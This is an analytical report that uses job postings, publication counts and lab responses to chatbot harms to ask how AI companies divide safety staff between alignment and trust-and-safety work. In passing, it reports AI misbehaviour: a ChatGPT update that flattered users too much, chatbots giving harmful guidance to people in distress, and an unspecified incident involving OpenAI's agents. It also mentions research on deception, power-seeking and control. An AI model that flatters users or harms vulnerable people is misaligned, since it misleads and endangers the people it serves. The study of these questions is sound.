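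eSafety asked these companies only about trust and safety, so its figures can't reveal any trade-off with alignment. But the notices are a good model for getting better data. They set one date for every company and asked about specific roles, and Character.AI's answer separated contractors from employees. eSafety can also require repeated reports, although this notice was a one-off. The same questions put to OpenAI or Anthropic every six months, with alignment and catastrophic-risk evaluation added, would answer much of what outsiders are now trying to infer from job advertisements.

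### What the labs are advertising

Labs' careers pages are public and constantly updated, so they are the obvious substitute for headcounts. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) examined open jobs at several leading labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. They collected the data in early March 2026 and compared OpenAI's and Anthropic's openings with those of a year earlier.

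The share of openings in sales and related work rose from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Within that category, jobs helping customers adopt AI grew from 5% to 11% of all openings at Anthropic and from 11% to 17% at OpenAI. Research made up 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Denain and Hutcheson reported no separate figures for safety, alignment, or trust and safety.

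Their results still matter for safety staffing, because growth in sales hiring reduces the share of every other job. Suppose safety jobs made up 6% of Anthropic's openings in early 2025 and then grew at the same rate as its other jobs outside sales. Jobs outside sales fell from 83% of openings to 69%, so the safety share would have fallen to 5%. Someone who saw only the safety share might blame a scandal or a loss of interest in safety, even though the drop came entirely from growth in sales hiring. A better measure would compare trust and safety openings only with alignment openings.

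The newsletter article *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* comes closer to separating the kinds of safety work. It used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to read the careers pages of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and sort 708 openings by function, apparently around the end of 2025. Anthropic had the most safety openings, including some for machine learning engineers on Safeguards, the team that handles misuse and user harm. OpenAI's safety openings were for conventional computer security, and its alignment team wasn't advertising any jobs.

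The article's job categories make it hard to compare trust and safety with alignment. "Safety/Security" combined AI safety, trust and safety, and security engineering, while alignment and interpretability counted as research. A lab's safety total would therefore have risen if it hired ten people to protect its servers, but not if it hired ten alignment researchers. The article mentions some jobs individually, including three interpretability openings at Anthropic, but gives no total for trust and safety or for alignment at any lab.

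OpenAI had only seven research openings across ten named research teams. The author suggested that the teams might be full, that OpenAI might be recruiting privately, or that it had moved on from research to selling products. Any of these could also explain why the alignment team had no advertisements. OpenAI has advertised alignment jobs at other times, including the Alignment Science and Alignment Oversight roles, so someone who checks its careers page only once could easily miss a team that does hire.

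The two studies also give different figures for the same labs. Epoch AI's data imply that OpenAI had roughly 50 research openings in March 2026, since its 21 chip jobs were 3% of all listings and research was 7%. That is seven times the newsletter's number from a few months earlier. The newsletter article put sales at about 40% of openings at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI's later figures were well below that, even though the sales share had been rising over the year. Some of the jobs may have changed, but different definitions more likely explain most of the gap. Analysts are also unlikely to agree on which jobs count as safety, because its boundaries are less clear than those of research or sales.

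Using AI to sort the jobs may add errors. The newsletter's author sensibly questioned most of Claude's findings before accepting them. On a similar task, Claude misclassified many private companies on the 80,000 Hours job board as nongovernmental organizations.

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, has ranked catastrophic risks from AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016. Its job board listed an average of 63 AI-related jobs a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024, according to its early 2025 analysis, *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*. The number rose during 2023, leveled off in 2024 and reached a record in January 2025. In the year before the analysis, 80,000 Hours saw fewer safety-relevant openings at OpenAI and more at Google DeepMind.

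80,000 Hours lists only jobs that could contribute to a career reducing the largest risks from AI, so it would leave out most moderation jobs. Its analysis doesn't separate alignment from catastrophic-risk evaluation or from trust and safety. Most of the growth may also have happened outside the labs, since nonprofits were usually the most common employers on its job board. 80,000 Hours also acknowledged that it had become better at finding jobs, so some of the 67% increase between 2023 and 2024 probably reflects more thorough searching.

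The priorities of the job board's editors may also have affected the trends. Demand for policy skills on the board rose after mid-2023, around the time 80,000 Hours moved AI governance to the top of its career rankings. Employers may have wanted more policy staff that year as governments began to address AI risk, or the editors may have searched harder for policy jobs to list.

Between March 2023 and March 2026, the board carried 645 listings from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, 253 of them from Anthropic. Even though the board is devoted to the largest risks, information security was the most common skill, required in 48.7% of the listings, ahead of software engineering at 39.2% and research at 37.1%. Many listings required more than one of these. Security work, such as stopping outsiders from stealing a model, matters for safety but doesn't fit neatly into any of the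 four kinds. The skill labels are also too general to separate the four kinds, because an alignment researcher and someone developing a classifier for abusive messages might both count under research.

### Why advertisements can mislead

Denain and Hutcheson warn that one advertisement may lead to one hire, ten hires or none. A team with 20 openings may be large and growing, or may not exist yet. High turnover also adds postings. Staff who spend their days reading violent and sexual material may leave sooner than researchers, and a lab that keeps replacing them will keep advertising even if the team never grows.

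The number of open postings also depends on how long each one stays up. Suppose a lab hires 12 alignment researchers and 12 response analysts a year, advertising one job of each kind every month. If a research job takes six months to fill and an analyst job takes one, its careers page would typically show six research jobs and one analyst job. A reader might conclude that the lab was expanding alignment six times as fast, when it was hiring equally for both. Using contractors as analysts would make the error worse, because their jobs usually appear on another company's careers page.

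Shortages of experienced people probably lengthen some searches. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) examined 69 openings at eight AI safety organizations on June 17, 2026. Only 6% were accessible to people early in their careers, and 46% had explicitly senior titles. Anthropic's careers page had a similar share of early-career openings, but most of the jobs listed there aren't in safety, so that is weak evidence about its alignment or Safeguards teams. The study didn't sort jobs by kind of safety work.

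Its method would be useful for this because every opening came directly from the organizations' own hiring systems, not from an editor's selection. A researcher could collect one lab's openings this way each month, sort them by the same written rules, and record when each advertisement appeared and disappeared. The results would show whether Safeguards openings rose after a scandal and whether alignment openings fell. The sorting would rely on job descriptions because titles are becoming narrower. Labs now advertise for specialists in evaluation infrastructure, red teaming or preparedness, and a search for "AI safety engineer" would miss many of these jobs.

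Even a complete record of job postings would miss internal transfers. Executives could move ten alignment researchers onto suicide prevention for three months without advertising a job, and the researchers might keep their titles. Job postings that show no crowding out are therefore poor evidence that none occurred.

### The counts beside the scandals

Listings at 80,000 Hours rose during 2023, at the same time as public warnings about extinction, and leveled off in 2024. That fits the idea that attention to extinction created jobs aimed at the largest risks. But job postings at OpenAI and Google DeepMind apparently moved in opposite directions over the year to early 2025. If general concern about AI had been the main influence on the labs, both should have advertised more jobs. Conditions at each company probably mattered more, especially at OpenAI, which had just lost many of its safety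 staff.

Public attention in 2025 to self-harm by chatbot users offers a better test, because OpenAI was the lab most exposed to it. If scandal drove hiring, OpenAI should have been advertising the most trust and safety jobs. A few months later, the newsletter counted the most safety openings at Anthropic and found mainly conventional security jobs at OpenAI. This is only weak evidence against a simple link between scandal and hiring, since OpenAI might already have filled the jobs, used contractors or reassigned people, and the count has no earlier figures for comparison.

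The same data don't support crowding out either. OpenAI's alignment team wasn't advertising jobs, but the count also doesn't show the company recruiting many people to protect users. The clear gain was in sales. Alignment and trust and safety may both have been losing out to the commercial side of the company, though a share of job postings can't establish that any safety team shrank.

Olson's estimate and Kolter's testimony came in March and May 2026, before that summer's security incidents. After OpenAI disclosed the incident involving Hugging Face, its communications staff had to deal with its agents' behavior, as did its engineers. The trade publication Marketing Brew reported that OpenAI was hiring people to work on its public messages about safety, and that Anthropic and the AI company Cohere had recently advertised similar jobs. Cohere wanted a senior manager for "global public affairs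 and policy narratives." Such a job might appear in a search for safety openings, but the person hired wouldn't make a model safer. A lab that added only jobs like this after an incident would be a fairly clear case of decoupling.

The largest surge of attention came in September 2026. According to Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that month in a post that drew 159 million views and brought existential risk to the center of public conversation. All of these headcounts and posting studies predate the surge, so none can show whether labs responded by hiring alignment researchers. A new count at OpenAI would also be hard to compare with Kolter's, because the company merged its safety and research organizations that July, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*.

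## What labs publish: research on alignment compared with research on deployed products

Unlike job advertisements, which labs take down, research papers stay public for years and list their authors, subject and date. Several groups have used papers to work out which kinds of safety research labs favor, and found that companies publish far more about alignment and testing than about harm from products people already use. The division of staff may differ a lot from this, because trust and safety teams write few papers.

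### Work that rarely becomes a paper

Alignment researchers run experiments and usually write papers about them. An analyst who spends a shift reading violent threats has no findings to publish. An engineer who improves a classifier has good reason to keep the details secret because abusers could use them to avoid detection. Research on real conversations also raises privacy and legal problems.

Suppose a lab has 40 alignment researchers, who publish 20 papers a year, and 120 trust and safety staff, who publish two. Alignment makes up 25% of the staff and 91% of the papers. After a scandal, the lab hires 60 more people for trust and safety, who together add one paper a year. Alignment's share of the staff drops to 18%, but its share of the papers falls only to 87%. Anyone who read only the papers would think the safety staff worked almost entirely on alignment and that the scandal had changed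 very little.

This probably explains part of the gap between the forum post's figure of 15 safety researchers at OpenAI and Kolter's total of about 200, since the post relied partly on publications. Even research on companies' responsible AI work comes mostly from academics. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviewed 161 empirical papers and found that 87% had academic authors, while only about 20% had authors from industry.

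Labs also leave some alignment research unpublished. The forum post *On closed-door AI safety research* lists several possible reasons, including the time it takes to write a paper and the risk that the findings would help people misuse models. A published test may also end up in a future model's training data, which would make the test unreliable. Current and former staff have said that labs held back some safety research, in some cases because of public relations concerns, but the post describes this evidence as limited and anecdotal.

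*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that the share of papers with an industry author at five AI conferences peaked between 2018 and 2021 and had fallen by 2024. A drop in one lab's alignment papers could therefore mean that it has fewer alignment researchers or only that it publishes less of their work.

### Research on products already in use

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed count of company research. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) from January 2020 through March 2025. Each had at least one author from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI or one of six American universities. Most came from OpenAlex, an open research database, but it had no papers from Anthropic, so the researchers also gathered papers and research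 posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. They left out system cards, the documents in which labs report safety tests of a new model. That probably removed a good deal of the labs' published work on product safety.

To find the safety research, they first kept papers with at least one of about two dozen words, such as "safety", "bias", "privacy" or "evaluation", in the title or abstract. This removed roughly half. An OpenAI model then judged whether the remaining papers really concerned safety or reliability and rejected about two-thirds of them. That left 1,178 papers, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities. A model then assigned each paper to one of eight categories:

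- alignment
- testing and evaluation
- ethics and bias
- risks after deployment
- interpretability and transparency
- privacy and security
- safety of AI agents
- policy and governance.

Because each paper could have only one category, some work on product harms was counted under other categories. Several papers on sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its users, were counted as alignment research.

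Strauss and colleagues then adjusted the counts for authorship. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, they credited OpenAI with half a paper. This "fractional authorship" prevents a university project with one OpenAI co-author from counting as much toward OpenAI's total as a paper written entirely at the lab. The adjustment reduced the count of safety papers from 383 to 255 for the companies and from 795 to 438 for the universities. The adjusted figures are better for studying staff because they come closer to measuring how much of the work a lab's own people did. However, they still give the researcher who ran the experiments the same credit as a co-author who commented on a draft, and they count a two-year project the same as a two-week one.

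After the adjustment, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' generative AI papers and 12% of the universities'. Within the companies' safety research, alignment and testing grew rapidly, while risks after deployment remained a low priority. Strauss and colleagues plotted these yearly figures without printing the numbers, so the direction of the changes is clearer than their size. Company research on bias also declined, leaving the subject to academics. Most testing took place before release. The researchers used two AI models to check the papers on testing, and the models classified only 15% to 35% as dealing substantively with products in use.

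These trends reflect Google's publishing more than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Google DeepMind, which in this dataset includes other parts of Google, accounted for 969 of the companies' 1,527 generative AI papers after adjustment. OpenAI accounted for 64 and Anthropic for 62, so a large change at either could go unnoticed in the companies' total.

The study's best-known result is that only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes uses or risks of deployed AI, compared with 6% of the universities' papers. These figures came from a separate keyword search of titles and abstracts. The table gives the number of papers on each subject, adjusted for authorship.

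| Subject | Companies | Universities |
|---|---:|---:|
| Factual and coding errors | 24 | 28 |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 8 | 53 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 15 |
| Effects on behavior, such as persuasion | 6 | 16 |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 16 |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 |

The 4% is a share of all the companies' generative AI papers, and it includes many that aren't about safety. Only 26% of the papers on medicine and 18% of those on finance counted as safety or reliability research, so the companies published even less on risks in these fields than the 4% suggests.

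The search also missed most of the harms that later caused scandals. None of its lists had a term for suicide, self-harm, child safety or sexual deepfakes, so a paper on how chatbots answer suicidal users would have counted only if it contained another word on the lists. The terms for effects on behavior included "sycophancy", "addictive", "persuasion" and "reward-hacking", the last of which is a standard subject for alignment researchers. The 4% is a reasonable estimate for the chosen subjects but a poor measure of all research on user harm. The number of papers on moderation and filtering, only four in the whole database, is more telling because those subjects are central to trust and safety.

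Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a philosophy focused on existential risk. They argue that companies have the best data on how their products hurt people and the strongest reasons not to publish it. That is plausible, but it makes publications weaker evidence of how labs divide their safety staff, because a company that studied these harms closely and kept the results private would have the same publication record as one that ignored them.

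### Which alignment research companies have reason to fund

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) divided alignment and related research more finely in an earlier study, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. They looked for papers from January 2022 to July 2024 on the websites of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and among preprints whose first author worked at one of these labs. They kept 80 that could help in developing AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse, and assigned each to the research approach it fitted best.

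| Approach | What researchers try to do | Papers |
|---|---|---:|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on people's judgments, even for tasks people struggle to judge | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Translate a model's inner workings into concepts people understand | 19 |
| Robustness | Keep a model reliable when it gets unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 |
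| Power-seeking | Measure and reduce attempts to gain power or resources | 3 |
| Honest AI | Make a model's statements match what it has learned | 3 |
| Safety by design | Develop kinds of AI whose safety is easier to prove | 2 |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 |
| Model organisms | Build simple models with a dangerous trait in order to study it | 1 |

The study also found no papers on the safety of interacting AI systems or on control, which means limiting the damage a model could do even if it worked against its developers. It deliberately excluded work on systems already in use, so it can't show how much labs favored alignment over trust and safety. The later count by Strauss and colleagues reused part of the study's data, so the two aren't fully independent.

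Its analysis of incentives is more useful here. Because papers would miss unpublished work, Delaney and colleagues asked how each approach helps a company's reputation, its compliance with regulation and the usefulness of its products. Training on human feedback helps with all three. It makes a chatbot much more helpful and less likely to insult a user or explain how to commit a crime. Interpretability does little for a company's reputation with customers, but it impresses technical recruits, and laws that require companies to explain AI decisions could make it necessary. Companies may also fear that progress in interpretability would bring such laws sooner.

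Labs have much less to gain from publishing research on model organisms. News that a lab had deliberately built a deceptive model could alarm the public, and the results could encourage regulation. The results could also hurt the company in court by showing that it knew about a danger, so fear of liability can discourage research on future risks as well as on injuries to users.

These incentives also make it harder to separate alignment research from work on user harm. Human feedback, the approach with the most papers, is also one of the best ways to keep a chatbot from embarrassing its maker. A scandal over a chatbot's answers could therefore increase alignment research, though probably the kind that improves the next release. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to prefer ready-to-use methods over speculative ones such as debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person judges. A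 count that put both kinds of method under alignment would not show a shift from long-term questions to urgent repairs.

The study predicted more company research on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning, and found little reason to expect much growth in research on model organisms, safety by design or interactions between AI systems. OpenAI's work on confessions fits the prediction about honesty. Anthropic has continued to publish on model organisms, which the study said might happen despite the weak incentives because Anthropic's researchers had pioneered the approach. Corporate incentives evidently predict the research of labs in general better than that of a lab whose staff have strong views about what matters.

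Labs are difficult to compare because their publishing habits differ. In a forum discussion of *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, one author said the study included Anthropic's "Circuit Updates" because Anthropic's website called it a paper. If Google DeepMind was stricter about what it called a paper, the study would have counted more of Anthropic's informal work than of Google DeepMind's.

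### Opposite trends at OpenAI and Anthropic

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) compared how the labs' publications changed over time. The analysis covered 59 OpenAI blog posts from 2016 to 2025, 86 Anthropic posts from 2021 to 2025 and 233 Google DeepMind papers from 2023 on. Finke used a Google model to estimate, from the title alone, the probability that each publication was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke counted a publication as safety research if its safety probability rounded to one, and then fitted a curve for each company.

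The safety share rose at OpenAI, apparently rose slightly at Google DeepMind, and fell at Anthropic. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from its work around 2023, and that someone judging by current output might rank the two labs equally. But the samples were small, and the companies' 90% confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did.

A reader of the forum version of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* found a more serious problem. Anthropic publishes much of its safety research only on a separate alignment blog, which Finke hadn't included. The reader gave 15 examples, including a joint alignment evaluation with OpenAI, and said there were many more. Most seem recent, so leaving them out would make Anthropic's safety share appear to fall. Suppose its main site had 20 posts in a year, 8 of them about safety, and the alignment blog had another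 12 safety posts. Including the alignment blog would raise the safety share from 40% to more than 60%.

Finke replied that a second version would have to include the missing posts, but in June 2026 Finke's page still had the original analysis. Until someone repeats the count using both blogs, the decline at Anthropic is weak evidence of any change in its research. Finke had also suggested a harmless explanation, that the people building products such as Claude Code had begun to publish more.

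Another reader objected that labs rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable. The safety share of published work may therefore be much higher than the safety share of all research. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its chatbots, which lowers its safety share.

OpenAI's rise may partly reflect a change in vocabulary. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, counted words in 424 articles on OpenAI's website. "Safe" and related words appeared 64 times in 2022 and 687 times in 2024, while "alignment" fell from 57 to 40. These are raw totals, so they also depend on how much OpenAI published each year. If a company uses the word "safety" more freely, a model that reads only titles may find more safety research even if the work hasn't changed. "Safety" can also appear in writing about teenagers, biological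 weapons or a board committee, so a rising count doesn't show which kind of work grew.

Finke recommended the Future of Life Institute's safety index as a much better measure. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, partly for its technical research, and ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment. The index considers much more than blog titles, but because it combines research with governance and transparency, a lab could improve its grade without reassigning any researchers.

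### How far research on safety and ethics overlaps

These studies do not identify a large academic literature on trust and safety. The nearest equivalent is AI ethics, the study of harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Ethics papers sometimes examine the tools that trust and safety teams use. Several have found, for instance, that classifiers for toxic language treat speakers of African American English unfairly.

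Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, compared research on AI safety and AI ethics in 69,290 papers from ten major conferences. They defined safety narrowly, as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. Safety papers rose from 34 (0.5% of the total) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213, so safety overtook ethics in 2025. Growth in safety papers changed most sharply between 2023 and 2024, when the number rose from 160 to 580. This followed the public warnings about extinction, but also ChatGPT's success, which gave researchers a powerful new kind of system to study.

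Ethics research nearly quadrupled over the same period, which looks more like expansion than crowding out. However, its share at the machine learning and language technology conferences had dropped to 4.2% by 2025. These conferences accept papers from anyone, so the figures are a better description of the field labs recruit from than of the labs themselves.

Safety papers at these conferences also rarely focused on catastrophe. Of these papers, 72% were about interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about control, deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, and just two of those were about control. Only 0.8% of safety papers used evidence from deployed systems, compared with 4.8% of ethics papers. Most safety papers study how models work and how they fail in tests, so a rise in "safety" research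 at conferences does not by itself show that researchers have abandoned present harms for the most extreme risks.

Silva and Oduro counted social bias in language models as ethics unless a paper treated it mainly as a safety problem, and they acknowledge that this partly determines whether research on race is counted as ethics or safety. They classified papers by title and abstract, so they would have missed harms that a paper discussed only in its main text.

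In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) studied how the fields of AI ethics and AI safety treat each other. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers from journals, conferences and the websites of 35 labs and individual researchers. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously it engaged with the other field's positions, and again on how far it combined the concerns of both fields.

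By these scores, 95.4% of the papers did little to combine the two fields' concerns or discuss their disagreements. Of the other 163, 72 combined concerns from both fields without discussing the disagreements in depth, and 59 combined them and engaged with the other side's positions. The remaining 32 mostly rejected the other field's approach, sometimes on the grounds that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be in this group.

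Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers themselves, but their initial agreement with the model was modest, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining concerns, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These figures rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the final figures overstate independent agreement. Better scoring would still be unlikely to reverse the imbalance, because it is so large.

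Safety and ethics research overlap in subject much more than the 95.4% figure suggests, since that figure describes how rarely papers discuss the other field. Researchers in both fields study how to make models understandable, prevent people from bypassing safeguards and train systems on human values. They also worry about unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. Only ethics papers use words about racial disparities or people's ability to challenge an automated decision. Self-improving AI systems and backdoors hidden in models are mainly safety subjects.

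The shared subjects are the best ones for a lab to expand, since a better way to stop users from bypassing safeguards could both protect teenagers and block instructions for a biological weapon. But people who can do both jobs may be hard to find. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analyzed 6,442 conference papers and found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. If labs recruit from these separate groups, they may find it easier to hire new specialists after a scandal than to reassign their existing ones.

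### How papers could reveal a shift

Comparing a lab's papers with its own earlier output avoids some of these problems. Trust and safety teams may always publish little, but a drop in alignment papers after a scandal over user harm would be worth investigating. Strauss and colleagues found that company research on alignment was accelerating through March 2025, which is evidence against the idea that present harms had already displaced alignment research. Their data don't cover the period after self-harm by chatbot users became prominent later that year. A new count would have to run well into 2026, because papers can appear months after researchers finish the work.

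A study of lab publications should also compare labs. If OpenAI's alignment papers fell by half while Anthropic's held steady, an industry-wide retreat from publishing would be an unlikely cause, though OpenAI might still have decided on its own to publish less. Following individual authors would help distinguish a change in publishing policy from a transfer of staff. An alignment researcher who began writing about mental health would be direct evidence of a transfer, which job postings can't provide. Someone who stopped publishing but stayed at the lab could have moved to product work or could be doing alignment research in private, so the study would need an interview or a public profile to determine which.

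Researchers could also repeat the search for high-stakes subjects with "suicide", "self-harm" and "deepfake" added to the terms. If one lab went from zero to ten papers a year, that would show that some of its researchers had taken up those subjects. If the number stayed at zero, the lab might still have hired 100 people to deal with these harms.

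## How labs responded to harms to users

A lab whose product hurts someone often has to explain itself to a court, a regulator or a minister, and its explanations can include staffing details that rarely appear in research papers or job advertisements. OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Character.AI have all faced this pressure since 2024, over suicides, a school shooting, sexual images and chatbots' conversations with children. They responded mostly by changing their software and rules. They disclosed few new employees, and neither their statements nor the press investigations identify an alignment researcher whom a lab moved to user protection.

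### Self-harm and emotional dependence at OpenAI

OpenAI's staff discussed this danger years before it became news. In 2020, they argued over Replika, an app that used OpenAI's technology to let people create chatbot friends. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, tested how the technology answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) traces these early warnings through interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

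At least some of OpenAI's safety researchers were working on emotional dependence before any lawsuit forced them to. In late 2024, they and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran the company's first study of users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT. They surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. The people who used the chatbot most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average.

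In early 2025, OpenAI's investigations team monitored ChatGPT for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm. That April, Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, warned that a planned update flattered users too much. OpenAI released the update anyway because users in trials had preferred it and returned to it more often. Two days after the release, following widespread mockery, the company decided to withdraw the update. It then sped up its work on tests for sycophancy. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

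The pressure grew in August, when the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI. Raine had killed himself in April after discussing suicide with ChatGPT for weeks. In September, the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, began an inquiry into chatbot companies, and the Senate held a hearing. By late November, OpenAI faced five wrongful death lawsuits.

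| 2025 | What OpenAI did | Kind of response |
|---|---|---|
| March | Hired a full-time psychiatrist | Staff |
| August | Released GPT-5, a default model that flattered users less | Software |
| August 26 | Disclosed work with more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries | Advisers |
| September 2 | Published a 120-day plan and began sending some sensitive conversations to a model that reasons before it answers | Announcement and software |
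| October 3 | Retrained the default model to respond better to people in distress | Software |
| October 14 | Named a council on well-being | Advisers |
| October 27 | Added two mental health subjects to its standard tests for new models | Rules |

The psychiatrist is the only new employee in the table. Landymore reported in *OpenAI Says It’s Hired a Forensic Psychiatrist* that the company wanted help researching how its products affect users' mental health. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis*, the psychiatrist started in March. That was a month before Raine's death and five months before the lawsuit, so the lawsuit can't explain the hire. Also in March, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, began to receive strange emails from users who thought ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. The company may have hired the psychiatrist in response to its own evidence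 or as part of an earlier plan.

Outside clinicians did far more of the visible work. OpenAI reported working with more than 90 physicians in August and more than 170 clinicians in October, drawn from a pool of nearly 300. The two figures aren't fully comparable because the October one includes psychologists, but the project clearly grew after the lawsuit. OpenAI did not disclose how many hours the clinicians worked, but 170 of them working two hours a week would equal about eight or nine full-time employees.

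OpenAI's expert council had eight members, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI forms expert council to bolster safety measures after FTC inquiry*. Some of them had already advised OpenAI on which parental controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager seemed to be in distress. OpenAI wrote in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) that it remained responsible for all decisions, so the council can influence products but cannot block them.

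OpenAI's response changed how its chatbot behaved. In the company's automated tests, the share of acceptable answers to users who seemed emotionally dependent on the chatbot rose from 50% to 97% between the August and October versions of GPT-5. Clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable answers from the October version than from GPT-4o, the older model that many users had grown attached to. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that independent testing by Stanford psychiatrists, working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, also found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

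The new tests may also outlast the publicity. OpenAI now checks how new models handle users' emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide, such as psychosis and mania. Staff have to maintain these tests and decide what to do when a model fails one.

The size of the problem helps explain why OpenAI retrained the model instead of hiring reviewers to read conversations. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of suicidal planning or intent, which was 1.2 million of about 800 million people. Spending five minutes on each person's conversations would take 100,000 hours a week, or 2,500 reviewers working full-time. OpenAI had about 200 safety staff in total when Kolter testified the following year.

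Retraining a model takes far fewer people, but they need some of the same skills as alignment researchers, so one might expect a lab to borrow alignment staff for this work. There are hints that OpenAI did. In June 2025, Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, gave an internal talk about protecting vulnerable users, and colleagues offered to help. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also reported that teams from across OpenAI worked on the new features. Neither detail shows that anyone left alignment research, even temporarily.

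### Andrea Vallone's move to Anthropic

Andrea Vallone founded OpenAI's model policy research team and spent three years at the company. In 2025 she led its research on how a model should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependence or mental illness. In November, when public attention to that subject was near its peak, news broke that she would leave at the end of the year.

She then joined Anthropic's alignment team. She reports to Jan Leike, who led safety research at OpenAI until May 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*.

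OpenAI lost a leader of this work while the harm was in the news, which suggests that attention doesn't simply pull people toward the harm being covered. A count by team name would record her move to Anthropic as a transfer from user protection to alignment. That could be misleading, because if she does similar research there, the main change is the name of the department.

One researcher's departure is also weak evidence about OpenAI's staffing, since the company may have replaced her quickly or promoted someone from her team. Anthropic gained an alignment researcher who knew a great deal about harm to current users. A lab could want that knowledge whether it was more worried about lawsuits or about future models.

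### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, after its automated system flagged her conversations about gun violence and sent them to human reviewers. About a dozen employees discussed the account, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation. The managers decided that the conversations did not meet OpenAI's threshold for a report, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm.

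Having more reviewers might not have changed that decision. The software found the account, and several of the people who read the conversations were alarmed. The dispute was over the rule and who had the authority to apply it.

After the Journal's story appeared, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa. Sean Fraser, the justice minister, told the company's representatives that the government would make changes itself if OpenAI didn't do so very quickly, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recounted in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*. Two days after the meeting, on February 26, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, sent Solomon a letter. In it, O’Leary (2026) promised that the company would:

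- work with the Canadian government and experts to strengthen its criteria for telling the police about a user, keep examining how it judges risk, and be transparent about its reports
- establish direct points of contact with Canadian law enforcement
- direct distressed users to helplines and other support in their own country or region
- get better at detecting banned users who open new accounts, and give priority to the most dangerous
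- periodically reassess the thresholds at which its software flags possible violence.

O'Leary also offered to help bring together companies and local groups to develop best practices. The promise about banned users addressed OpenAI's failure to discover Van Rootselaar's second account until after the police released her name.

The letter contains no staffing figure. O'Leary came closest to mentioning new staff when she wrote that mental health and behavioral experts "now help us assess difficult cases." She did not specify whether they were employees, contractors or occasional advisers. She also wrote that OpenAI had partnered with mental health, behavioral and law enforcement experts "several months" earlier. The shooting had happened only 16 days before the letter, so the partnership can't have been a response to Tumbler Ridge. It might have been a response to the lawsuits of 2025, or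 to staff who thought the old threshold was too high.

Most of the promises involve rules or software, but they would still create work for people. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had already made its criteria more flexible and would have reported Van Rootselaar's account under the new ones. Looser criteria send more hard cases to human reviewers, whom OpenAI had described in August 2025 as "a small team." Unless the team grew, each case would get less attention.

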